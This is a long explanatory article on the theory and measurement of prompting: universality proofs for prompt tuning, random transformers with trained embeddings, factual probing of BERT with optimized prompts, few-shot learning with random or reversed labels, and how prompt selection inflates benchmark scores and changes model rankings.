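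*Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proved universality for transformers with a single attention layer. The prompts in such proofs can be extremely long. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) calculated the prompt length this construction would need to memorize just two short input-output pairs, with vectors of the size BERT uses. It was more than 10^(10^640), even with an allowed error about as large as BERT's longest embedding vectors.

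*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (Nakada, Ji and colleagues, 2025) constructs a more compact transformer, with seven layers. The prompt describes another neural network, which the transformer runs on the question. Each weight matrix in that network is a sum of products of two vectors, and the prompt lists these vectors with a marker for the layer they belong to. For a single question, each generated token holds the output of one layer of the described network. The same seven layers can run a network of any depth.

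For functions of p variables with s continuous derivatives, the error falls roughly as T^(−2s/p), where T is the prompt length. With a special activation function, a fixed number of prompt vectors (2,592 for functions of one variable) is enough to approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. This works only because the vectors' entries have unlimited precision, so a fixed number of them can hold any amount of information.

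| Construction | Weights | What the prompt contains | What the frozen network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Lai | Random | Labelled examples | Averages the labels of similar examples |
| Wang and colleagues | Specially built | The number of a function | Looks up that function |
| Nakada and colleagues | Specially built | The weights of another network | Runs that network |

Nakada and colleagues' network can follow a method written in its prompt, which is a real and very general ability. The random weights in Hsu and Lai's network only let it compare and average. In all three constructions, however, the prompt determines which function the network computes, so a high score on one task would not show that the frozen weights were better suited to that task than to any other.

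### Two examples that one layer cannot learn

Each of Hsu and Lai's questions is a single vector. Questions to a language model contain many tokens, and different questions can end with the same token, such as a question mark. Wang and colleagues proved that a shared last token can make prompting fail on a one-layer transformer. They constructed two examples, with inputs [x₁, x₀] and [x₂, x₀], and showed that no prompt of any length can make the network answer both correctly.

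The network produces its answer at the last position, where both inputs have the token x₀. Attention at that position is a weighted average of a part aᵢ from the question and a part q from the prompt:

λᵢ · aᵢ + μᵢ · q

The weights λᵢ and μᵢ are positive and can differ between the two questions. The vector q cannot, because it depends only on the prompt and x₀. Let zᵢ be the result that attention must produce for the correct answer. Then

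q = (zᵢ − λᵢ · aᵢ) / μᵢ

must hold for both questions. Now suppose that a₁ and a₂ are at right angles to each other and to both targets, z₁ and z₂. The equation for question 1 says that q has a negative component along a₁, while the equation for question 2 says that this component is zero. No prompt can satisfy both.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three such pairs of examples. Adding prompt vectors stopped reducing the error once the prompt reached a certain length. Retraining the layer's feedforward weights, which process each position separately after attention, brought the error almost to zero.

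The proof assumes that the weight matrices have full rank, which is usually untrue of transformers with several attention heads. Meyer and colleagues removed this assumption and extended the result to several heads, and to answers that need only be approximately right. Both results apply only to a single layer. In a deeper network, the first layer can add information from the rest of the question to x₀, so the second layer no longer receives the same vector in both cases.

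### How much a prompt can hold

Hsu and Lai's construction uses one prompt vector per example, and they leave open whether fewer would be enough. Wang and colleagues proved that for any one-layer transformer and any n smaller than the network's width, some dataset of n examples needs at least n prompt vectors.

Meyer and colleagues found a limit for transformers of any depth by counting. Suppose that no vector is longer than r and that the network has Lipschitz constant L, so a small change in the prompt changes the output by at most L times as much. Two prompts that differ by less than about ε/L then give outputs that agree to within ε. This leaves only a limited number of prompts with noticeably different effects. The number of possible answer lists grows exponentially with the number of questions, so at some point there are more lists than prompts. With m vectors in each answer, a prompt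 of T vectors can produce arbitrary answers to at most about

(T / m) · log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε)

questions. Beyond that number, the share of answer lists that any prompt can produce falls exponentially. The limit grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. With r = 30ε, L = 1,000 and one vector per answer, it is about five answers per prompt vector.

This limit applies to arbitrary answers, so it does not prevent a short prompt from eliciting many correct answers that follow a rule the weights can already compute. For example, a model trained to add does not need an extra prompt vector for each sum.

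Meyer and colleagues also proved that a fixed network has a maximum number of items, however long the prompt. Attention computes averages, so a very long prompt matters only through the proportions in which it contains different vectors. When the vectors have limited magnitude, the number of noticeably different mixtures is finite. This maximum seems far too large to explain why language models do worse with long prompts, although Meyer and colleagues present their result as a formal explanation of that. The maximum is at least (2Lr)^D, where D is the number of dimensions of the vectors. For BERT, D is 768, so even with Lr = 1 the maximum would be over 10²³⁰ items.

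An absolute maximum is compatible with Hsu and Lai's theorem, which allows any accuracy with a long enough prompt, because the two results make different assumptions about the length of the prompt vectors. Meyer and colleagues fix a maximum length. Hsu and Lai let the vectors get longer as the prompt grows, in proportion to n^(2/(2α + d)) for a network of fixed width. With α = 1 and d = 2, a prompt with 100 times as many vectors needs vectors about 10 times as long. The vectors must get longer because packing more examples into the same space requires a smaller bandwidth, which means larger scores. Extending the odd-or-even prompt to the numbers from 0 to 999 also requires longer vectors. The vector for 999 must satisfy A p = 3,996 and b · p = β − 1,996,002, compared with 12 and β − 18 for the number 3.

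The proof by Wang and colleagues avoids the maximum differently, by using a new set of weights for each level of accuracy. Real models have fixed weights and store numbers with limited precision, so the limits apply to them. Wang and colleagues saw signs of these limits when they tuned a soft prompt for LLaMA 7B, a trained language model. The prompt's size kept growing until the error stopped falling.

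Text prompts are more restricted, because each position must hold one of the embeddings in the model's vocabulary. These embeddings will almost never include the vectors that Hsu and Lai's equations require. In Nakada and colleagues' framework, a fixed vocabulary limits which networks a prompt can describe, because the networks' weights must be combinations of the available vectors. Every text prompt corresponds to some soft prompt, so a proof that no soft prompt works also rules out text, as Wang and colleagues note. However, proving that a soft prompt exists does not show whether a text prompt could do the same.

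### Random transformers with trained embeddings

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, got random transformers to do more by training more than a prompt. They froze the middle layers at their random starting values and trained the token and position embeddings and the unembedding, which turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. A soft prompt adds vectors before the question but leaves the question's own embeddings and the unembedding unchanged.

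The four tasks were:

- adding two numbers modulo 199, so that 150 + 100 gives 51
- finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in a sequence
- adding two 10-digit numbers
- deciding whether a sequence of up to 60 parentheses is balanced

The table gives the median test accuracy over ten runs, in percent. All networks had two layers.

| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 |
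|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0 | 1.3 | 100.0 |
| Finding a value | 100.0 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
| 10-digit addition | 100.0 | 26.6 | 100.0 |
| Parentheses | 100.0 | 87.3 | 92.3 |

Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic abilities are present in transformers before training and need only a suitable encoding. For modular addition, answers stored in the trained parts would not have helped on the test, which used pairs of numbers that were not in the training data. Storage was a concern because those parts contain roughly 400,000 parameters, while the complete table has only 39,601 sums.

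Transformers with random layers were also poor at storing arbitrary facts in a separate experiment. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random number to each of 262,144 pairs and trained networks of width 128 to reproduce the assignments. A fully trained network got 80.54% of them right, and one with random layers got 4.53%.

The trained embeddings still supply a large part of the solution. For modular addition, they place the numbers on circles, as in fully trained networks, where adding modulo 199 amounts to adding angles. The frozen layers then combine the two numbers. This goes beyond the odd-or-even prompt, which gave every number above 3 the same answer, but every number needs its own trained embedding.

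Which parts need training depends on the task. With trained embeddings and a random unembedding, accuracy was still 100% on three of the tasks, but on modular addition it was 68.3% for training pairs and 1.2% for new pairs. Training only the unembedding did not give near-perfect accuracy on any task.

Zhong and Andreas suggest that random layers succeed when a task needs only a few of the network's many dimensions, because the embeddings can confine the computation to a small part of the network that happens to compute the right answer. To test this, they trained the embeddings and unembedding of random transformers to imitate other random transformers of various widths. The error rose sharply as the imitated network's width increased from 12 to 32. Random layers also did much worse on language. After training on simple children's stories, a network with random layers and about 10 million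 trained parameters wrote largely grammatical but incoherent text. It predicted the next word about as well as a fully trained network with 0.7 million parameters.

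## Facts from a random network: what prompts and examples teach

Optimized prompts can make an untrained network output correct facts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) found this in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* while measuring how many facts BERT had learned in training. BERT is tiny by current standards, with 110 million weights, but the study still shows clearly how evaluators can mistake information in the prompt for information the model learned in training.

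### The LAMA test

In 2019, Petroni and colleagues introduced LAMA, a test of the facts that language models pick up in training. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. For each relation, they wrote a sentence with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model is right if it gives the correct object a higher probability than any other word. Zhong and colleagues used a part of LAMA with 34,039 facts in 41 relations, and the score is the average accuracy over the relations.

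Petroni and colleagues treated BERT's score as a lower bound, because better prompts might bring out more facts. Other researchers then looked for such prompts using additional facts from Wikidata, an online database. Jiang and colleagues collected and paraphrased phrases, then kept those that worked best. Shin and colleagues used their token search, and Zhong and colleagues used soft prompts in a method called OptiPrompt. For each relation, Zhong and colleagues optimized the prompt on 800 training facts and used another 200 as a development set. Their best version started from the embeddings of the words in the manual prompt.

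The manual prompts scored 31.1%, and OptiPrompt scored 48.6%. None of the training facts were in LAMA, and knowing where Dante was born should not help anyone guess where John Donne was born, so the extra correct answers seemed to come from BERT.

### What other facts give away

Zhong and colleagues checked this assumption with two simple classifiers that had seen only the training facts. The first, which always gives the most common object for the relation, scored 17.3% on LAMA because a few answers dominate some relations. For example, French is the correct native language in 60% of cases, and Antarctica is the correct continent in 72%.

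The second classifier, Naive Bayes, also uses the words in the subject's name. For a relation r and a name with the words w₁, w₂ and so on, it picks the object o with the largest value of

P(o | r) · P(o | w₁) · P(o | w₂) · …

Here P(o | r) is the share of training facts for the relation that have o as their object, and P(o | w) is estimated from how often o occurs with names that contain w. This classifier scored 24.6%. On the relation "member of", it reached 59.6%, compared with 2.2% for always giving the most common answer, apparently because organizations with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA. On "manufacturer", it reached 62.0%, since product names often include the maker's name, as in Chevrolet Impala and BMW M Coupe.

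The training facts therefore reveal some of the test facts. Keeping the two sets apart stops a prompt from storing the test answers, but not from storing patterns that both sets share.

### Correct answers from a random BERT

To test whether prompts exploit these patterns, Zhong and colleagues optimized soft prompts for a BERT with entirely random weights. On a slightly reduced version of LAMA, these prompts scored 19.9%, compared with 50.8% for soft prompts on the trained BERT. The random network contained no knowledge of the world, so every correct answer came from either luck or fitting the prompt to the training facts. The theorem on untrained transformers shows that a soft prompt can carry such information in principle, and here gradient descent found prompts that did.

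Nearly all the correct answers came from repeating the most common object. With the prompt for continents, the network got 72.3% right by answering "Antarctica". Its answers were more varied with the prompt for languages spoken, where it got 25.3% right by answering "English" for some people and "French" for others. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the network used clues in the names or mixed the two answers at random.

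Shin and colleagues' token search scored 0.0% on the random BERT, presumably because the search is harder there. An evaluator who ran only this control would have concluded that the token search teaches BERT nothing. But on the trained BERT, the search found prompts for six relations that made the model predict the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. One prompt, which contained the words "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", made BERT predict "bishop" for every person in LAMA's questions about positions. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by removing prompts that contained proper nouns or correct answers.

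Even a one-word change to a readable prompt can have a similar effect. BERT completed "has the position of ___" with "bishop" 9.5% of the time, but this rose to 50.9% when the prompt was "has the position of a ___". "Bishop" was the correct answer 27.3% of the time.

In another control, Zhong and colleagues randomized BERT's embeddings but kept its trained middle layers. Soft prompts scored 45.8% on "member of", compared with 2.2% with the fully random network. The trained layers evidently helped the prompts use patterns in the names, even though BERT no longer had information about individual words. The fully random control therefore probably understates how much a prompt can teach a trained model.

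These controls grew out of earlier work on probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal activations to test, for example, whether the network represents parts of speech. A probe can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking for this with a control task in which each word gets a random label. A probe that does well on random labels must be memorizing them. Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure based on description length, the number of bits needed to specify something.

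### Easy facts and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA according to whether the answers could be predicted from the training facts. They called a fact easy if any of three models fitted to the training facts got it right: Naive Bayes, a BERT that started from random embeddings, and a BERT that started from entirely random weights. Here they trained all the weights of both BERTs. The table gives accuracy in percent for the ordinary, trained BERT.

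| Prompts | All 34,039 facts | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 34.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| Shin and colleagues | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

OptiPrompt raised accuracy over the manual prompts by 34.1 points on the easy facts and 8.7 points on the hard ones. Easy facts make up 31% of the test, so they contribute about 0.31 × 34.1 ≈ 10.6 points to the overall gain, and hard facts contribute about 0.69 × 8.7 ≈ 6.0. The sum is slightly below the actual gain of 17.5 because LAMA averages over relations instead of facts. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement was therefore on facts that a model could predict from the training data. For the token search, the same calculation gives more than four-fifths.

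The 48.6% is therefore not a lower bound on what BERT knows. But counting only the hard facts as knowledge would also be wrong, because BERT still got 41.5% of the easy facts right with manual prompts, which were not fitted to the training facts. BERT may know a fact that could also be predicted from the training data, and the score does not show how it reached the answer.

The gain on hard facts is better evidence of recall, but not proof. A fact counts as hard if three models failed to predict it, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may contain patterns that these models missed. A trained BERT can also combine such patterns with what it learned about names in pretraining. With OptiPrompt, BERT correctly predicted "Oslo" as the place where the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked. BERT might have learned this fact, or it might have predicted Norway's capital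 because the name is Norwegian.

Some of the gain on hard facts came from repairing bad manual prompts. With the manual prompt for citizenship, "[name] is ___ citizen", BERT got none of the 966 facts right. The test counts only the name of a country, such as "Norway", as correct, but an adjective fits the sentence better, and BERT completed it with "Danish" for the Norwegian Jens Evensen. On the hard citizenship facts, OptiPrompt raised accuracy from 0.0% to 39.0%, but Jiang and colleagues' prompts, such as "[name] is a citizen of ___", had already reached 31.9%. Most of this gain required only a properly worded sentence.

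Optimizing a prompt can also hide facts that other prompts retrieve. Asked for the continent of Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, BERT answered "Europe" with Jiang and colleagues' prompt and "Antarctica" with both the token search and OptiPrompt. For capital cities, where the training facts reveal almost nothing about the answers, the manual prompts scored 68.0% and OptiPrompt scored 59.6%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for capitals and that those prompts are hard to find by gradient descent.

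Later researchers tried to remove the shortcuts. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such tests, describes a dataset in which all objects are equally common, so a prompt gains nothing by favouring one of them. Another method adjusts the model's output so that every candidate object is equally probable when the subject is missing. Neither removes clues in the subject's name. A subset of LAMA leaves out the most helpful names, and OptiPrompt still scored 38.4% on it, compared with 21.8% for the manual prompts.

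### Examples with random labels

Few-shot examples can teach a model a new task, or they can just indicate which familiar task the evaluator means. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) records that researchers still hold both views.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this by giving the examples random labels, so an enthusiastic film review might be labelled "negative". Random labels contain no information about which reviews are positive, so a model that still classifies new reviews correctly must get that ability from its weights. The study covered 26 datasets and six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, usually with 16 examples per prompt. Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, and for most models the examples still helped.

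Other features of the examples mattered more. Scores often fell by 3 to 16 points when the researchers replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences. When they used random English words as labels, scores fell by 5 to 16 points for models that predict the label directly. Without the pairing of text and label, models did about as well as with no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show the model what kind of text to expect, which answers are possible and what format to use.

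Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, give a theoretical reason why a few examples can be enough for this. They assume that the training text is a mixture of many tasks, and prove that examples then serve more to identify a task than to teach it. Suppose that a model has learned 1,000 equally common tasks, and that each example is ten times as probable under the intended task as under any other. After n examples, the probability of the intended task is

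10ⁿ / (10ⁿ + 999)

This is 50% after three examples and 99% after five. The texts and the set of labels can provide much of this evidence even if the labels are on the wrong texts.

Later experiments found that labels often matter more than Min and colleagues had reported. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) fitted a straight line to accuracy as a function of the percentage of correct labels. Over 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong. In a task with two labels, random labels are wrong half the time, so this slope implies a loss of about 15 points. The slope for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The low values were mostly for tasks on which the model did little better than guessing even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower its accuracy much.

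*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) offers more reasons for the discrepancy. Min and colleagues had tested only one model with more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more strongly to random labels. The effect also grows with the number of examples. Accuracy can hide the effect, because a model may become much less confident in the right answer while still ranking it first. When Kossen and colleagues measured the probability of the correct label instead, the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2 did worse with random labels on all nine of their tasks.

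### New and reversed labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tested the two roles of examples separately. Their random-label condition measured how well a model recognizes a familiar task. Another condition removed all instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, so that "0" might mean "positive" in one prompt and "negative" in the next. The model had to learn the meaning of each number from the examples.

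With random labels, average accuracy over 16 datasets hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Even a 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with only eight examples. With arbitrary numbers as labels, large models improved steadily as they got more examples, while small models did poorly regardless. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with the numbers as with the ordinary labels.

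Large models can therefore learn from examples, but in these tests they had little to learn. If a model can already tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, the examples only need to show which kind is labelled 0 and which is labelled 1, which is one bit of information. With six categories, there are 720 ways to assign the labels, so the examples need to supply about 9.5 bits. Pan and colleagues caution that the models may be linking the new labels to concepts from training, which they call an advanced form of task recognition.

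Reversed labels test whether examples can overrule what a model learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the two labels across all the examples but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that fully followed the examples would score near 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed them. The GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing, and the smaller models in other families hardly changed their answers. Further training to follow instructions made Google's PaLM models better at learning arbitrary labels but worse at following reversed ones.

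Model size alone does not determine whether a model can learn reversed labels, however. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models followed reversed labels on film reviews about 52% of the time, no better than guessing. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested could learn reversed labels, including some with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that putting examples in the prompt worked badly on a reasoning task with "yes" and "no" swapped, while training on the examples worked much better. So an evaluator who sees a model ignore reversed examples can't conclude that the model can't learn the reversed task.

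Kossen and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 models on a task they could not have seen in training, which was to identify who wrote each new message in a private conversation between two of the paper's authors. With labelled examples, the models did significantly better than guessing, and larger models were more accurate. The examples must have taught the models which style belonged to which person, although the ability to detect differences in style came from training.

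### Longer prompts and new rules

More examples can teach a model more, up to a point. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model could learn reversed labels for financial news, but needed substantially more examples than it needed to adopt a persona. Kossen and colleagues found that performance levelled off when labels contradicted what models had learned in training, and none of the extra instructions they tried fully solved the problem.

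De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that learning from examples in a prompt meets the mathematical definition of learning but generalizes poorly. In a large set of experiments, the choice of model and the style of the prompt made little difference to accuracy once there were many examples. But the models relied on regularities in the prompt and were sensitive to changes in the kind of question, especially when they reasoned step by step. Their accuracy also varied between formally similar tasks. A high score after many examples may therefore not carry over to questions that differ from those examples.

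Current models can also learn new rules from a written description or a demonstration. In February 2026, *CL-bench* reported that leading models still struggled with 1,899 tasks that required new knowledge from long documents in the prompt. In November, *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 160 tasks in which they used a computer or controlled a simulated robot. Each task has an arbitrary rule, such as writing a notification in a particular letter case. When given the rule in writing, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 82% of the computer tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 76%.

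Liu and colleagues used two controls. The first removed the rule, and GPT-6 Astra's success rate on a subset of 37 computer tasks fell from 67.6% to 5.4%, so the prompt supplied information that the model needed and could not guess. The second tested each task under three different rules, because a model that acts out of habit can satisfy only one of them. When GPT-6 Astra learned the rules from videos, it succeeded on 48.6%, 48.6% and 75.7% of the tasks under each rule separately, but only 37.8% under all three.

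GPT-6 Astra learned the rules from the prompt but often lacked the skill to carry them out. Before it began the tasks, it answered 97.3% of multiple-choice questions about the computer rules correctly, but it completed only 57.7% of the corresponding tasks. For the robot rules, it answered 98.0% of the questions correctly and completed 19.6% of the tasks. An evaluator who saw only the failed robot tasks might wrongly conclude that the model had not understood the rules.

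Success can be misleading too. On 13 computer tasks, the four weaker models completed an average of 84.6% when the situation matched the video exactly, but only 46.2% when Liu and colleagues changed the details and kept the rule. Much of the higher score came from repeating the actions in the video. When the same models got the rule as text, changing the details made hardly any difference, because the text contained no sequence of actions to copy.

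## How choosing a prompt moves scores and rankings

A prompt that teaches a model nothing can still raise its score. If an evaluator tries many prompts on the same questions and reports the highest result, part of that result is luck. Part may be a real improvement, because some prompts let a model work better. Testing the chosen prompt on new questions separates the two, since only a real improvement carries over.

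### The best of 40 guessing runs

Suppose a model guesses on a test of 100 questions with four options each. Its average score is 25%, with a standard deviation of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 4.3 percentage points

An evaluator now tries 40 prompts, and the model guesses afresh with each one. The expected best score is about

25 + 4.3 · κ

where κ is the expected maximum of that many random draws from a standard normal distribution. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use the same quantity to predict how far prompt optimizers overstate their progress.

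| Prompts tried | κ | Expected best score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 29.5 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 32.7 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 34.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 39.0 |

On a fresh test, the model would average 25% again with any of these prompts. But 34% looks convincing to a reader who hears about only one prompt, because a single guessing run scores that high only about 3% of the time. The best score rises slowly as more prompts are tried. Trying 25 times as many adds less than 5 points, and information theory limits how large the inflation can be. The number of questions has a larger effect than the number of prompts, and the best of 40 prompts would average about 28% on a test of 1,000 questions and about 50% on a test of 16.

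Real prompts inflate scores less than this, because a model tends to get the same questions right whichever prompt it receives. An easy set of questions then raises all the scores together and gives no prompt an advantage. If the scores of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

25 + 4.3 · κ · √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.75, the best of 40 prompts would average about 30% instead of 34%. In Hu and Tang's experiments, language models rewrote their own instructions, and the rewrites shared roughly half of the noise in their measured gains. This overlap reduces the inflation to between two-thirds and three-quarters of what independent noise would cause.

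*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) says researchers should keep development and test questions separate even though the model's weights never change. The separation keeps the researcher's choice of prompt from biasing the final score, rather than guarding against memorization.

### Luck and improvement in the same search

Hu and Tang treat a prompt's score as its true accuracy plus noise. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of s, and the noise that prompts don't share has a standard deviation of e, the share of the winner's lead that is real is on average

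s² / (s² + e²)

With s = 3 points and e = 4 points, the real share is 36%, so a winning prompt that scores 10 points above the average prompt should keep a lead of 3.6 points on new questions. Using 16 times as many questions would cut the noise, e, to 1 point and raise the real share to 90%.

Hu and Tang measured both parts in GEPA, an optimizer in which a language model revises prompts after seeing mistakes. They tested Qwen3.5-4B. GEPA used 16 or 256 development questions to select the final prompt, and they scored the starting and final prompts on 600 held-out questions. In TREC, the model classifies questions by the kind of answer they need; in Banking77, it classifies bank customers' requests; and in GSM8K, it solves school mathematics problems. The table gives average gains in percentage points with 16 development questions.

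| Task | Gain on the development questions | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

About half of the gain on TREC was real, but almost none of the gain on the other two tasks was. With 256 development questions, the two measurements differed by at most 3 points. Luck made up an even larger share of the gain when GEPA started from a prompt that was already good. With 16 questions, it then reported improvements of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points. GEPA uses these inflated scores to choose among prompts. Agrawal and colleagues reported results on separate test sets, so the finding doesn't undermine their published gains.

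A larger development set makes the score less inflated, but it doesn't always lead to a better prompt. When GEPA could score only 1,000 answers, the 256-question version found three candidate prompts and made a tenth as many revisions as the 16-question version. The two versions had about the same real gain on TREC. The larger set did help MIPROv2, an optimizer that searches a fixed pool of proposed instructions. Its real gain on TREC was 11.4 points with 256 questions and 5.8 with 16.

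*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The winning prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and optimizer. Part of this gap may reflect real quality as well as luck, because the reference is close to a plain average over all the shortlisted prompts and the winner may be better than average. Picking the winner on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other half isolates luck better. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the result was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when they did both on the full set, so luck added less than a point on average.

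### Choosing with only five examples

In a 2021 study, Perez and colleagues distinguished "tuned" few-shot learning, where the researcher picks the prompt using many extra labelled examples, from "true" few-shot learning, where the researcher may use only the few examples that the model receives.

That restriction made it hard to find a good prompt. With five examples, two standard selection methods closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat a random choice only about 56% of the time. With the largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, one method found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick.

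How a prompt was chosen could also change which model scored higher. Models whose prompts were chosen using the larger set of labelled examples often outperformed bigger models whose prompts were chosen using only five. Some of that advantage is probably luck, because the "best" prompt was apparently the one that scored highest on the test questions themselves.

### When one party chooses every prompt

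Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied how much the choice of prompt can change a whole leaderboard. They tested six embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can search for, group or compare texts by meaning. Many of these models accept a short instruction along with the text. MTEB, a widely used benchmark for embedding models, normally runs each model with one instruction per task. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen had language models write about 40 plausible instructions, averaging eight words, for each of eleven tasks.

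Small differences in wording sometimes had large effects. On a task of finding evidence for factual claims, the model bge-large scored 0.873 with its default instruction and 0.309 with "Text representation for retrieval:". For most combinations of model and task, the standard deviation across prompts was a few percent of the average score, but for some it reached 30% to 45%.

They then recalculated the ranking in two ways. In the more extreme one, one model got its best prompt for every task and all the others got their worst. Each of the six models could reach or come close to first place this way, including bge-small, which normally ranks at the bottom. No public leaderboard lets one contributor choose everyone's prompts, but a company that publishes its own comparison with competitors can choose them all, and readers usually can't see how hard it tried to find good prompts for the competitors.

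In the milder case, a developer chose the best prompts for its own model while the other models kept their defaults. The paper's main example is bge-large, which rose from fifth to third. But when Kostiuk and Enevoldsen repeatedly resampled the tasks and prompts, its average rank improved only from 4.1 to 3.9. Bge-small improved most, from 5.6 to 4.2, and the top three models did not move. So developers who tune only their own prompts can gain about one place, mostly among models that were already close.

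Because Kostiuk and Enevoldsen picked the best and worst prompts by their scores on the test data, luck exaggerates these effects somewhat, but it cannot explain a drop from 0.873 to 0.309.

### Default prompts mislead too

Banning prompt optimization would not make comparisons fair. The default instruction for the three BGE models in the same study is "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:". MTEB used this instruction even for judging the sentiment of tweets, where bge-base scored 0.417 with it and 0.518 with "Label this example:". An unsuitable prompt can hide a model's ability, just as deliberate underperformance can.

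For this reason, Sadjoli and colleagues argue that evaluators should optimize the prompt for each model before comparing models. They tested five anonymous models from 2024 on eight datasets, three public and five from the software company SAP. GPT-4o proposed new instructions for each model, and the search kept a revision only if it scored higher on validation questions. Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after optimization averaged only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical orders, 0 means unrelated orders and −1 means reversed orders.

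Some of this reshuffling is noise. On OpenbookQA, a science quiz, tau was −0.11. After optimization, all five models scored between 94.8% and 97.2% on 500 questions. Each score has a standard error of nearly 1 point, so their order means little. But Model A's rise from 66.4% to 96.8% on this dataset was far too large to be noise, and the model had also reached 97.4% with a few randomly chosen examples in the prompt.

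With optimized instructions, Model D's score on GSM8K rose from 81.3% to 93.0%, overtaking Model B, which went from 85.0% to 89.7%. The scoring program took the last number in each response as the answer. In one case, Model D correctly worked out that a man had 91 trees left but ended its response with "after 10 years", so the program took 10 as the answer and marked it wrong. The optimized instructions included a direction to highlight the answer at the end. At least part of the original ranking therefore depended on how each model phrased its last sentence.

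Choosing among a few prompts can be enough to change a leaderboard. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin et al., 2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks from HELM, an established evaluation framework, using its standard prompt and four alternatives, including two produced by optimizers. With each model's best prompt, average accuracy rose by 6 points and the order of the models changed on five benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations from patients' notes, OpenAI's o3 Mini led Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with the standard prompt. With the best prompts, Claude led by 35.3% to 34.7%, effectively a tie.

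Most of the improvement came from asking the models to reason step by step. This raised the average over all models and benchmarks from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the two optimizers added only 0.1 points on average. o3 Mini gained little because it already reasons before it answers. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini beat Claude by 77.1% to 76.3% with the standard prompt, but Claude led by 79.7% to 76.2% when both got the same request to reason. Nobody had selected that request for either model, so a more thorough prompt search for one of them cannot explain the reversal.

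More recent models also differ in how much they gain. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, October 2026) tested six optimizers on eight models. The prompt search used 559 chess puzzles and the test used another 559. A model solved a puzzle only if it found every move. The table shows average accuracy over three runs for the baseline prompt and for each model's best optimizer.

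| Model | Baseline (%) | Best optimizer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | No gain |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.7 |

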